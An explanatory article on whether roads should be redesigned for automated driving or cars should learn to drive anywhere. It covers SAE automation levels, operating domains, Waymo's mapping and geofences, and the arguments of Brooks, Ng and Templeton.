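# Level 4 or Level 5: should roads be redesigned for automated driving, or should cars learn to drive anywhere?

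## Automation levels, operating domains and what redesigning a road can mean

In automated driving, hardware and software do all the driving, with no human watching the road. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver on board, already operate commercially on ordinary streets in several cities, but only within boundaries their operators set. Engineers, companies and planners disagree about what should come next. Some favour cars that drive themselves within stated limits of place, road type and weather, which engineers call Level 4. Others insist on Level 5, a car that could drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. People often confuse this dispute with another, about whether cities and highway agencies should alter roads to make automated driving easier, by anything from repainting markings to reserving lanes for automated vehicles.

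SAE International, a professional association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued the level numbers in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is usually known by its number, J3016. SAE wrote it jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. It defines terms and imposes no requirements.

### Who drives, and who deals with a failure

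SAE divides driving into parts and identifies who does each. What it calls the dynamic driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding where to go and when.

At Level 0 a person does all the driving, even in a car with automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, but the person must still watch the road and correct the car. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system. A Level 3 system still needs somebody ready to take over when asked, with at least several seconds' notice. Levels 4 and 5 don't need anyone ready to take over, so everyone on board is a passenger and may sleep.

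Level 3 and Level 4 therefore differ in how they handle trouble. When a sensor fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for, SAE calls the response the fallback. At Level 4 the system itself must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The car might halt in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or even drive back to the depot. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and summons help. A system that can do this nearly always, but sometimes needs a person, is Level 3 however good it is. SAE's scheme excludes cases where a car loses both main and backup power, or its computers die. The automated driving system can then no longer perform any fallback, and the vehicle may simply stop where it is.

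A car with an empty driver's seat may still rely on a person elsewhere. Under remote assistance, that person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the system keeps driving. In SAE's examples, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks, or recognises on camera that a large object in the lane is an empty bag. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, and SAE does not count this as automation. If a service depends on a remote person to take over the driving when the system fails, its system is Level 3, even with nobody in the car. SAE added its terms for remote support only in the 2021 edition, which also clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

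### What "unlimited" means at Level 5

A passenger could not tell a Level 4 car from a Level 5 car on a trip that both can complete, because the car does all the driving at both levels. The difference is that a Level 4 car can do so only within defined limits. According to Engadget's August 2026 explainer *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, can keep adding cities and kinds of weather but will stay at Level 4 as long as any defined limit remains.

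SAE's summary table lists the operating domain for Level 5 as "Unlimited", but its notes qualify this. The system must be able to drive "anywhere within its region of the world", in all road conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage in a conventional car. Its designers may not exclude night, rain or a particular district. A Level 5 car may pull over and wait in conditions that a person couldn't manage either, such as a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice. A car that can drive every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if the law or the market keeps it out of Canada and Mexico. The standard covers only roads open to the public, including car parks and campuses that admit the public.

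Level 5 requires a car to handle the same range of driving as an ordinary competent driver, so the fact that no car could get through a blizzard doesn't show that Level 5 is impossible. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a companion standard better known as ISO 34503, uses a looser description, "operation is possible everywhere", which is easier to refute.

A level records what the manufacturer designed the system to do. In the notes, SAE accepts that no complete set of tests could verify a level, and adds that a system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 just because it cannot drive one particular road. This weakness favours manufacturers, because a company could declare a Level 5 design and J3016 would give an outsider no procedure for proving it wrong.

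### The operating domain

A Level 4 car can drive itself only within its operating domain, which the standards call the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE defines it as the conditions in which a system is designed to function, including restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The road features matter to the argument about redesigning roads because a manufacturer can require a lane line, a median or a barrier for its car to drive itself.

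The manufacturer sets the operating domain, and outsiders cannot fully discover it by testing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, concedes this in *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) and concludes that manufacturers owe regulators and road operators a proper description. Its method has four steps: identify the road network, describe the fixed infrastructure on it, identify the constraints within it, and describe the result in a narrative. Cities can turn these steps into questions for any company that wants to operate there. They should also ask why the company chose its boundaries, since SAE points out that a boundary may reflect expected revenue or a company's attitude to risk, so a robotaxi company's absence from a town does not prove that its cars could not drive there.

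ISO 34503 supplies a common vocabulary for such descriptions. It sorts conditions under three headings:

- Scenery covers whatever stays in one place. It includes the type of road, from motorway to shared space, its curves and gradients, junctions, signs, surface and edges (snowbanks have their own entry). Lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or missing. Zones such as geofenced areas, school zones and mobile work zones also belong here, a geofence being a mapped boundary outside which a driverless service does not operate.
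- Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snowfall, particles in the air, light and connectivity. A car that needs a data link can therefore leave its domain by losing the signal, much as it can by driving into fog.
- Dynamic elements cover the other road users and the vehicle itself.

These conditions can depend on one another. In ISO's examples, a system may have a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, or may operate only in light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, or may operate in heavy rain for up to two minutes. While driving, the system compares current conditions with the written domain. If it is about to leave that domain, it must stop safely, hand over to a person who is ready, or continue in a reduced mode.

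ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions in the place where the car will work. No written domain will ever cover everything that occurs there, but engineers can narrow the gap by widening the range of conditions the car handles, or a road authority can narrow it by changing the street.

### One commute, with snow at the end of it

A commuter might set out from a city street on a December morning, join a motorway, meet roadworks halfway and arrive in snow. Waymo's cars illustrate the limits a real system could face on such a trip. On 14 August 2026, Waymo (2026) described their intended domain as all types of road accessible for ride-hailing and deliveries, including freeways and rural roads, at all speed limits and in all rain and fog. The cars do not yet run driverless when snow or ice has accumulated over a wide area.

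A Level 4 system may engage only inside its operating domain, so home and office must both lie within the geofence. Waymo publishes such a boundary for Northern California, where the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an extension in November 2025. If the office is a mile outside the boundary, or thick snow already covers the area, the service has to refuse the booking.

How much of the trip a Level 4 car can drive depends on its operating domain. ASAM, a standards association, describes low-speed pods whose domain consists of set urban routes. Such a pod could not make this trip at all. A private car with a Level 4 motorway feature drives itself only on the motorway, so the commuter must drive to the ramp and again after the exit. If the commuter has fallen asleep and ignores the prompt to resume driving, the car stops itself. A car with Waymo's stated domain drives on the city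 streets and continues onto the motorway.

If the operator knows that roadworks have closed part of the route, it can send the car another way. If not, the car may find its own path through the temporary lanes, get one from a remote assistant, or stop. Stopping delays the traffic behind, but driving in because the system failed to recognise the closure is worse. An operating domain protects people only if the car can detect that it is leaving the domain. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in June 2026 after some had entered construction zones.

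Snow begins to hide the lane lines. A system can continue through a short stretch of missing lines by using its map or following the vehicle ahead. Once snow has settled widely, Waymo's limit applies and the car must find somewhere to stop before it reaches the office. A competent human driver would slow down and keep going. So would a Level 5 car, until the storm became a white-out, when it could also pull over. On this commute, a Level 5 car differs from a Waymo-like Level 4 car in that it could go to an office outside the Level 4 car's service area and could keep driving on settled snow until a white-out.

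### Are the levels worth keeping?

The level number was not much use in predicting that journey. A pod, a motorway feature and a robotaxi can all be Level 4, but each would have reached the limit of what it could drive at a different place. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, concluded from this that the levels should be dropped altogether. In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful*, an October 2016 post on his blog, 4brad, he proposed calling any vehicle that can drive unsupervised a robocar and putting the effort into classifying the roads and conditions it can handle.

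He argues that the numbers measure only how much supervision a car needs, which may not be the most important thing about it. They also look like steps in a progression, although Level 2 systems assume a supervising driver, and many have no path to the orders-of-magnitude higher reliability that an unmanned car needs. Level 3, in his view, is a Level 4 car that relies on handing over control while moving, which Google judged unsafe after trying it in 2013. He calls Level 5 "academic" because no company has a commercial reason to build a car that drives everywhere.

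Much of this criticism is right, and SAE has conceded a fair part of it. J3016 now states that the levels are names, not ranks, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It also states that level and domain are separate axes, which the scheme combines in one list for simplicity, and that an accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 feature has to give both. The industry still treats the levels as a ranking. J3016 rules out fractional and qualified levels, but carmakers have turned to "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3, according to Huang (2026) in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*.

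Templeton is less convincing on Level 5. He illustrates it with a safari guide who leaves the track on private land to follow a leopard over rocks and through streambeds. J3016 covers only public roads, so Level 5 does not require this kind of driving.

A classification of roads also cannot establish what the person in the driver's seat must do. A dry motorway can be the operating domain of a Level 2, Level 3 or Level 4 feature. The person must watch the road constantly at Level 2, must be ready to take over at Level 3, and may sleep at Level 4. Buyers, police and courts need to know which of these applies. The label "Level 2+" abuses the scheme but also shows its use, because the "Level 2" in it still means that the person is the driver. Regulators have also based rules on the levels. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reported that in July 2026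 China was moving a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles through approval.

ISO 34503 now provides the classification that Templeton asked for, as a supplement to the SAE levels. It describes roads and conditions, and uses the levels to specify which systems it applies to. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) derives 21 driving behaviours from the conditions in three kinds of domain, so that testers can turn a description of a road into pass-or-fail scenarios. It makes sense to keep the levels for settling who is responsible for the driving, the one thing they do well, and to discuss roads in terms of operating domains.

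### Six ways to change a road

"Redesigning the road" can mean a pot of paint or a ban on human drivers. In rising order of how much they alter, the main proposals are these:

1. Clearer markings and signs. A crew repaints worn lane lines and replaces confusing signs. Human drivers benefit as well.
2. Digital notices. The road operator publishes closures, and the current state of traffic signals, in a form that cars can read. The road itself stays as it was.
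3. Roadside sensors. Cameras or radar at a junction detect what an approaching car cannot see and send it on by V2X, meaning direct radio or network links between vehicles and their surroundings.
4. Dedicated lanes. The authority reserves a lane for automated or connected vehicles, or gives them priority in it.
5. Separate tracks. Barriers keep everything else out. This is old technology: SAE notes that airport shuttles and people movers have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses that physical barriers protect.
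6. Districts closed to human drivers. A commenter under Templeton's post urged cities to convert whole areas at once, so that robocars would never have to deal with human motorists. Templeton replied that a quick switch was "simply not a possible option".

The big step in this list is from sensors to dedicated lanes, because the last three proposals take space or access away from some road users, which paint, data and sensors do not. The cost and the politics also change at that point.

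When roads provide digital notices and sensor data, designers must decide whether cars will depend on that information or merely use it. SAE reserves the word "cooperative" for systems that depend on outside communication for important functions, and objects to calling them autonomous. If a car needs the data and the transmitter fails, the car is outside its operating domain and has to stop. Several schemes now grade roads by the support they give to automated vehicles.

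How wide the operating domain should be and whether the road should change are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

| | Road left as it is | Road changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow operating domain** | Robotaxis inside a geofence, such as Waymo's | Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks; automated shuttles in a dedicated lane |
| **Wide operating domain** | General self-driving: one system for any road, with no preparation of the road or approval area by area | A car that can drive anywhere, and also uses closure notices and signal data where a road operator supplies them |

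Robotaxis already carry passengers on unmodified roads, meaning public roads with nothing added for automated vehicles. They belong in the top left of this table, Level 4 on unmodified roads. The choice between "redesign the roads or wait for Level 5" omits that option because it compares only the top right with the bottom left. Engadget, citing the American road safety regulator, reported that no Level 5 car was on sale to consumers as of August 2026.

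The bottom-right case is missing too. By definition, a Level 5 car may take advantage of improved roads but must be able to drive without the improvements. If a car needs roadside equipment, that equipment is part of its operating domain, and the car is Level 4 unless every public road in the region has it. Equipping only some roads can expand where Level 4 cars can drive, but it cannot make them Level 5.

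## The case for changing the roads

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, believes self-driving cars would have arrived sooner if people had changed the roads as well as the cars.

Brooks (2023) argues in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* that whenever people changed how they moved themselves and their goods, they also built on a massive scale: Roman roads, wharves, canals, railway tracks, paved roads, motorways, airports and worldwide air traffic control. The technology enthusiasts who promised driverless cars were used to spreading software, which needs no construction, and they assumed that driverless cars would replace driven ones one for one on unchanged streets.

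Brooks calls the effect of those promises a "dis-service". He writes that for about a dozen years people stopped discussing how to instrument roads to make automated cars safe, because they imagined that everything would happen on board. He points out that even driverless trains are uncommon and run on separate tracks.

A car on an ordinary road has to work out everything from its own sensors and maps. The road's operator already knows some of it, such as which lane a crew has closed and which signal is green. If the operator sent those facts to the car, the car would have less to work out, so engineers should be able to make it safe enough sooner. Brooks does not specify the equipment he has in mind, but two engineers had published a list seven years earlier.

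### The modest version

In 2016 Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Yuanqing Lin, head of its deep learning institute, wrote an article in *Wired* under the headline claim that self-driving cars wouldn't work until the roads changed. But they asked only for what the trade journal Highways Magazine summarised as "modest changes" to make up for what the cars did badly. Ng thought AI had become good enough for such changes to suffice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Baidu wants a shift in how we think about self-driving cars*.

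Some advocates of changing the roads wanted construction plans filed in advance. When a crew shifts the lanes overnight, a car with a stored map has to notice that the map is wrong, recognise the cones, and work out which path the crew intends. With advance notice, the operator can route the car around the roadworks. Waymo's cars still have trouble in construction zones. Even Brad Templeton, whose "first law" for robocars is to leave the infrastructure alone, had proposed logging roadworks, as he notes in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*.

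Hand signals are harder. Ng and Lin wrote that no automated car of the time could reliably respond to a construction worker waving it on or holding it back. The car has to spot the person, judge whether that person has any authority, tell whether the gesture is meant for it or for the car behind, and interpret the gesture. They proposed sending the instruction electronically, through a wireless beacon or an app. Addady (2016) reported in *Fortune* that police could also use the app to guide cars around a closure or warn them that somebody was directing traffic. The car would then have the smaller problem of verifying that the message came from a police officer. Ng and Lin also wanted ambulances and fire engines to be able to alert cars electronically, since sirens and flashing lights are suited to human ears and eyes.

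Most cameras in 2016 could not make out the colour of a traffic light when the sun was directly behind it. Extra signals at awkward junctions would keep at least one of them visible. Sending the signal's state to the car by radio would remove the need to see the light at all. Ng and Lin accepted that more sensitive cameras might solve this problem without any change to the street.

Clear lane markings help a car find its lane. According to the article, repainting them also helps people and computers anticipate where other drivers will go, which neither can do once the paint has worn away.

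Two of the article's examples fall outside all of these measures. One is a lorry with a "Makes Wide Turns" sign, which a human driver knows to give room. The other is a group of children watching an ice cream van across the street, who may dash over to it. Beacons and paint don't help in either case, so Ng and Lin relied on making the cars conspicuous and predictable, and on people learning how they behave. The proposals therefore deal with rare events that whoever is in charge of the road knows about, and leave the car to handle those that other road users create without warning.

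Ng and Lin's plan was a Level 4 plan. They proposed preparing a few shuttle routes first and then expanding to entire cities, rather than converting a whole country at once.

### Did earlier vehicles need new infrastructure to work?

Trains needed purpose-built infrastructure from the start, because a locomotive can't run without track. Boats, cars and aircraft are weaker precedents for changing the roads, because they were in use before anyone built infrastructure for them. Boats carried goods along rivers long before anyone dug a canal. In 1888 Bertha Benz drove about 100 km from Mannheim to Pforzheim on roads built for horses, and Ford gave the Model T high ground clearance because its buyers lived on dirt roads. Early aircraft took off from sand and grass. American airlines opened their first air traffic control centre in 1935, at Newark, after traffic there had grown enough to make collisions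 likely.

In most of these cases the vehicle worked first, and the infrastructure then let large numbers of people use it, faster and with fewer deaths. A speaker in the Mack Institute's *The Future of Autonomous Driving* describes cars this way, saying that highways, traffic lights and lane lines made them work more safely and effectively.

Brooks wrote in January 2018 that horseless carriages "demanded a whole new infrastructure of paved roads". He was right if he meant mass motoring. That meaning would also be consistent with his definition of success in the same post, which requires a business that makes money from driverless cars and excludes demonstrations.

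A commenter on Templeton's post went further, arguing that the roads built for cars between about 1925 and 1975 far exceeded anything automated driving would require. This is a good reply to the claim that road changes are unaffordable. But much of that construction served a technology that was already widespread, since Americans owned about 20 million motor vehicles in 1925. If driverless cars follow the same course, they will become common on existing roads before the roads change.

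The argument depends on driverless cars resembling trains, and Ng and Lin chose the railway as their precedent. People learned to keep off the tracks, and railways added crossings with lights and bells. In 2016 it was reasonable to believe that a computer, which can't improvise as a motorist can, would need similar help to drive at all. Robotaxis have since disproved that by carrying paying passengers on ordinary streets, but they haven't shown that driverless cars can become as common as ordinary cars without help.

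### From "easier" to "sooner"

Suppose engineers need *D* years to build a car that can drive without roadside support, and a shorter time, *d*, to build one that can drive with it. Road authorities meanwhile need *R* years to install that support. The supported service can start only when both the car and the road are ready, which takes the longer of *d* and *R*. Changing the roads lets automated service start sooner only if *R* is also shorter than *D*.

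On a single shuttle route *R* may be short, and there the inference from "easier" to "sooner" is sound. Across a country it is doubtful. Chace (2026), in *The Need for Speed*, testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, puts the number of American traffic signals at over 350,000 and the manual work of retiming one junction at 70 hours. At that rate, retiming 350,000 junctions once would take about 24.5 million hours, or some 12,000 working years, before anybody had fitted a single radio. (She cites the figures to recommend software that does the job almost instantly, which would help with timing plans but wouldn't bolt equipment to poles.)

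The best evidence against Brooks's claim comes from his own August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer. His example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich, in 2012 he rode in a Google car, and in 2026 he found Waymo licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Roadside sensors and transmitters are also hardware, and there is no obvious reason why they should have spread faster than the cars.

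If only some police officers have the app, a car still has to understand hand signals, so its engineers save very little work. But the car has to interpret those signals less often, which means fewer stops in traffic and fewer calls to remote assistants. That can matter a great deal for a large fleet.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo said its cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about the outage so that they could proceed more decisively. This is roughly the kind of outside knowledge that Ng and Lin had in mind, and Waymo could provide it without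 changing any streets. A transmitter on the signal pole might have lost power along with the lamps.

Engineers had also tried starting with the road. *The long, winding road to fully automated cars*, a summary on the forum MetaFilter, describes public demonstrations of wire-guided roads into the late 1990s, and dates the industry's real growth from the driverless-vehicle contests that DARPA, the American military research agency, began in 2004. A forum post is thin evidence, and no country ever equipped its whole road network. Brooks's counterfactual therefore remains open, but this history does not support his claim of "much more quickly".

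### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published forecasts with specific dates and promised to review them every year until 2050. He expected cities to introduce special lanes for driverless cars, boundaries separating those cars from human drivers, and many small changes to parking and pick-up rules.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A public freeway lane only for cars in driverless mode | No earlier than 2021 | No such lane by 2021; forecast counted as correct |
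| A lane where cars communicate and drive closer together and faster than people may | No earlier than 2024 | No such lane by 2024; forecast counted as correct |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable district | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | Still open |
| Most US cities have such rules in most of their downtown | No earlier than 2045 | Still open |
| A driverless taxi in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within a limited area | No earlier than 2032 | A service that "looks and feels like this" by January 2025 |

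The January 2026 scorecard left all of these verdicts unchanged. A "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct even if the event never happens, so the two lane forecasts support Brooks's caution but not his view of roads. He largely conceded this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), where he called himself "technically correct" about the first lane but added that he had thought it was the way to get automated cars onto freeways safely, and that nobody seemed to be working on it. In January 2024 he wrote of the second lane that no plans existed anywhere for infrastructure to communicate with cars, although Michigan was already planning a connected corridor.

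Brooks had bet that the first reserved lane would be the leftmost one on Highway 101, between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. By the end of 2025, he reports, Waymo was driving some customers on stretches of that freeway in ordinary traffic. Waymo pulled back from freeways the following year, which suggests that his worry about safety there had some basis.

Of Brooks's road forecasts discussed here, only the one for a closed district has a final date, so it is the only one that can prove too optimistic. He had called the district the "starting point for a turning of the tide" towards driverless cars. In a July post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) concludes that no city except perhaps Singapore has even considered a ban. He calls himself "overly optimistic" and says the final date is "in grave danger".

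Brooks's taxi forecast, by contrast, was too pessimistic. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service arrived eight years earlier than he predicted, though he has reservations about its choice of drop-off points and its use of remote staff. He thinks relying on those staff falls short of Level 4. He is mistaken under J3016, because a system that takes advice and continues driving is still Level 4. His point about cost is stronger, since every remote assistant reduces the saving from having no driver. Still, the taxi service is the only one of the five developments in the table that has happened, and the only one that needed no change to the road.

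### Who holds this view now

Laura Chace heads ITS America, an association whose members include road agencies and companies that sell them technology. In her June 2026 testimony, she called for a "digital intelligence layer" over the physical network, with V2X, smart work zones and alerts inside vehicles. Much of her evidence concerns human drivers. In an Illinois study, drivers who received digital alerts reacted to emergency vehicles from four times as far away as they did with flashing lights alone. Chace was confident that automated vehicle technology will work, and asked how to enable "safe scaling". She also mentioned an Iowa pilot that ran automated transit on gravel roads with unmarked lanes, which suggests that automated vehicles do not always need lane markings.

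State road agencies mostly want money and common formats. AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Comments on USDOT's Digital Infrastructure Plan* (2026) reports that their association called federal investment "critical" and asked for shared data standards, for transport in general rather than for automated vehicles specifically. In a roadmap, the Washington State Transportation Commission lists clearer and more reflective markings for cameras and lidar, and notes that Michigan adds wider striping during larger construction projects. For DDOT's *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), researchers interviewed cities, states and operators, who stressed "adaptive infrastructure". The agencies have yet to settle what that should include. The Transportation Pooled Fund Program's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pooled Fund Study (PFS) Phase 2*, a joint project led by Ohio, still has on its agenda the question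 of which investments they need to make.

In *The Future of AVs is about Roads as much as AI*, Shavel, a fellow at an infrastructure think tank, argues that automated vehicles are a challenge "in our built environment" as well as in software. He wants planners involved alongside technologists, but warns against rebuilding cities solely for these vehicles, given the damage motorways did to many urban centres.

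China has gone further towards building the equipment. Caixin Global's *Beijing Lays Groundwork for Self-Driving Infrastructure* (2024) describes draft city rules for developing V2X infrastructure and gives a forecast that the smart infrastructure market could reach 417.4 billion yuan by 2030. It was still unresolved who would be liable for crashes and which communication protocols would be used. Japan also has a roadside programme.

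In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026) set out a national strategy for automated vehicles. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the strategy rules out smart infrastructure or V2X as a precondition for deployment. But the department also plans to work with states and industry on common data formats, which, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, could be used for real-time notices of emergency closures, work zones and temporary lane shifts. Federal plans therefore include the advance notice of roadworks that Ng and Lin requested, but cars must be able to drive without it.

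## The case for restricted services on roads as they are

The idea that cars must drive without help from the road is much older than the federal strategy. Brad Templeton proposed it in 2007 as the "first law of robocars", before he worked on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. His 2021 essay *Forget smart cities, you need to make your infrastructure stupid* words the law as "You don't change the world to fix your problems." He recalls that nobody doubted it at first, because it seemed ridiculous for small teams of programmers to ask for special roads. People began to doubt it when governments and large carmakers had joined in and such requests began to look realistic.

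The law allows an automated car to avoid difficult roads. Templeton expects every operator to exclude some, and objects only to making operators wait for somebody else to improve them.

### Four reasons to leave the road alone

In *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, Templeton gives four reasons not to depend on changed roads. A car that needs a changed road can work only where somebody has changed it, and for a long time there will be very few such places. The carmaker also doesn't control those changes, so if a city delays the work, the company's engineers can only wait. Cities build slowly, and people change their habits even more slowly. Finally, software improves faster than most people expect. He thinks programmers will usually solve the problem before the builders finish, even though construction looks easier to plan.

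Templeton's example is Waze, the navigation app. Transport planners who wanted to measure traffic had paid for magnetic coils and cameras, which covered a few streets. Then a small team in Tel Aviv gave away an app that collected the same information from drivers' phones, and soon had it for roads all over the world. Templeton adds that people replace their phones every year or two, while roads last for decades. By the time a roadside device is widespread, it has to compete with phones many generations newer than the ones its designers knew. He points to DSRC, a V2X radio system designed in the 1990s, which was losing to a newer rival before anyone had deployed it widely.

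Waze is a good example for traffic, because every car on a road adds a measurement, but a worse one for roadworks, because only the crew knows that a lane has closed until the first car arrives. That may be why Templeton makes an exception for logging construction. He also allows an exception where there is "a proof from physics" that a digital device couldn't do the job better. A car's camera can't see through a building, so by his test there is a case for a sensor at a blind junction.

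Templeton is in effect predicting that engineers will finish a car that drives unaided before road authorities finish installing roadside support. This has already happened for taxis inside a geofence. In Stanford CIS's *Michigan plans dedicated road lanes for autonomous vehicles*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies vehicle automation, described road builders as saying that if they build it, the cars will come, and the other side as answering, "we're coming. Why are you building?"

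### How a map replaces roadworks

In Templeton's alternative, the operator first chooses streets that the car can already handle and that people will pay to travel on, then maps them in far more detail than a navigation app needs.

Waymo (2020) described how it maps streets. Staff drive a car down each street while its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, records the shape of everything around it. Waymo turns the recording into a map of lane lines, kerbs, crossings, signs, speed limits and traffic signals, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. Some entries record local law, such as San Francisco's "Safety Zones", where passengers board buses and streetcars and a car generally may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph. Waymo also finds oddities while mapping, such as the hundreds of mannequins outside shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, which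 software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross.

The car uses the map to find its own position, which satellite navigation can't do reliably in tunnels or between tall buildings. It looks for the position where its sensor measurements match the map. If the map puts a signpost 20 metres ahead of the car's estimated position and the lidar measures 19.4 metres, the estimate is about 60 centimetres too far back. With many landmarks in several directions, the software can correct the car's position and heading together.

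This is why worn lane markings suited Google's car better than fresh ones. Templeton gives the example of a line broken two-thirds of the way down beside a repair crack shaped like a duck. That combination occurs in only one place, whereas fresh paint looks much the same for the length of the street. He says the calls for better paint came from less advanced teams, whose cars followed the lines without a map. If he is right, the repainting Ng and Lin had asked for does little for a car with a good map.

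The map also contains the position of every traffic signal. Once the car has located itself, it can use simple geometry to work out exactly which pixels of the camera image must contain the lamp, even with the sun behind it. The software then only has to judge the colour of those pixels. That doesn't help if glare has washed them out, so better cameras matter too. As a rule, the car doesn't go unless it can confirm a green light, which prevents it from running a red but may leave it blocking the road. For the rare signal that the car can't read, Templeton suggests getting the time of the next change from the city's central computer, which needs no work on the signal itself.

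Streets change after they are mapped. When a Waymo car's sensors detect something that differs from its map, the car can adjust its path or take another route. It also reports the change to the operations centre and the other cars, so only the first car to arrive has to handle a change it wasn't told about. Templeton lists that car's options as driving without an accurate map, calling a remote operations centre, or pulling off the road if it has no radio contact. He would keep empty cars out of areas without data coverage. He expected such situations to be very rare, but many can occur at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut.

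Engineers put unusual situations from the road into a simulator, vary them, and open more streets as the car learns to handle them. The domain can also shrink. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with the California regulator, reserves the company's right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather.

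### Where, not when

In *Steps to autonomous cars*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2018) argued that when self-driving cars arrive depends on where they have to drive. Phoenix is easier to drive in than San Francisco, which is easier than Naples or Moscow. He expected companies to start in the easy places because the benefits there were large, rather than wait for a car that could handle Kathmandu. Highways make up 80–90% of a long-haul lorry's mileage, so a lorry that drives itself only on highways is worth having, even if a person has to drive at each end.

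Waymo's timetable supports Evans. The company opened its service to everyone in San Diego on 14 October 2026, plans a public service in Munich towards the end of 2027, and aims to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. Evans was less accurate about which roads were easy. He ranked freeways as easier than city centres, but Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it took them onto freeways. A car meets fewer kinds of situation on a freeway, but it is in much more danger if it stops in its lane there.

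Evans also imagined a town that closed its centre to human drivers during the day, leaving it to automated taxis that might look like golf carts. A street can become easy for automated cars because the cars have improved or because the town has changed the rules, so his argument doesn't settle whether to change roads. It does explain why a company can start selling rides long before its cars can drive everywhere.

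A taxi company can sell any trip that starts and ends inside its boundary, as long as there is a usable route. A car buyer pays for the whole car at once, and will want it to drive to their mother's house as well as the office. Waymo told riders that it designs its service areas to cover the trips they need to make, such as to shops and late shifts, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). In Las Vegas, Waymo covered only 24 square miles in October 2026, but it had added the airport and signed partnerships with a stadium and a large resort. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reported that Waymo's Houston area was about the same size in April and included downtown. A ride-hailing company can send a human driver for trips outside the area.

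This is good business, but it means some people wait much longer than others. Templeton says companies will start with the most lucrative routes and solve problems on commercially unimportant roads later. A town with few taxi customers could get no service even if its streets are easy to drive.

### Objections from Templeton's readers

Some readers of Templeton's post questioned whether the law was too strict. One argued that very small changes to roads could save an enormous amount of AI research, and that teaching cars to handle the last 0.001% of situations would eventually cost more than replacing the roads where they occur. Templeton replied that even tiny changes to infrastructure take decades to become universal. Mapping can deal with missing lines and strange signals much sooner, and he thought it would be cheaper than altering the road even if people had to check every inch of the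 map.

His reply answers only half of the objection. Engineers can stop working on a problem only if it has disappeared from every road where the car might go, so large savings in research do require changing all of those roads. But a city could work one junction at a time to fix the few roads that a finished car still can't handle.

Another reader gave the example of a street that falls outside a car's operating domain at sunset because the car can't read the traffic light. A connected signal would bring the street back into the domain. Templeton partly agreed. If a car could read 99% of signals, he saw no harm in asking the city to fix the others or publish their state online, as long as the company kept trying to improve the car.

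He worried that officials might turn a helpful improvement into a requirement. If they decided that cars were safe enough only on roads that met some standard, the cars would have to stay off all the others, and he guessed that they would then be 1% as useful and save 1% as many lives. If the law instead required cars to cope with bad lane markings, he estimated that competing companies would solve the problem ten times faster than governments. These numbers are rhetorical, but the worry is reasonable. The American strategy of September 2026 shows one way to avoid the risk, by ruling out V2X as a condition of deployment.

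The same reader, who lived somewhere with harsh winters, wondered whether road changes could help there too. So far Waymo has prepared for winter by working on the car. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had trained its software in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before starting in Denver, and had designed its newest system with snowier roads in mind. Cold cities already own ploughs to clear snow from the carriageway, which connected signals can't do.

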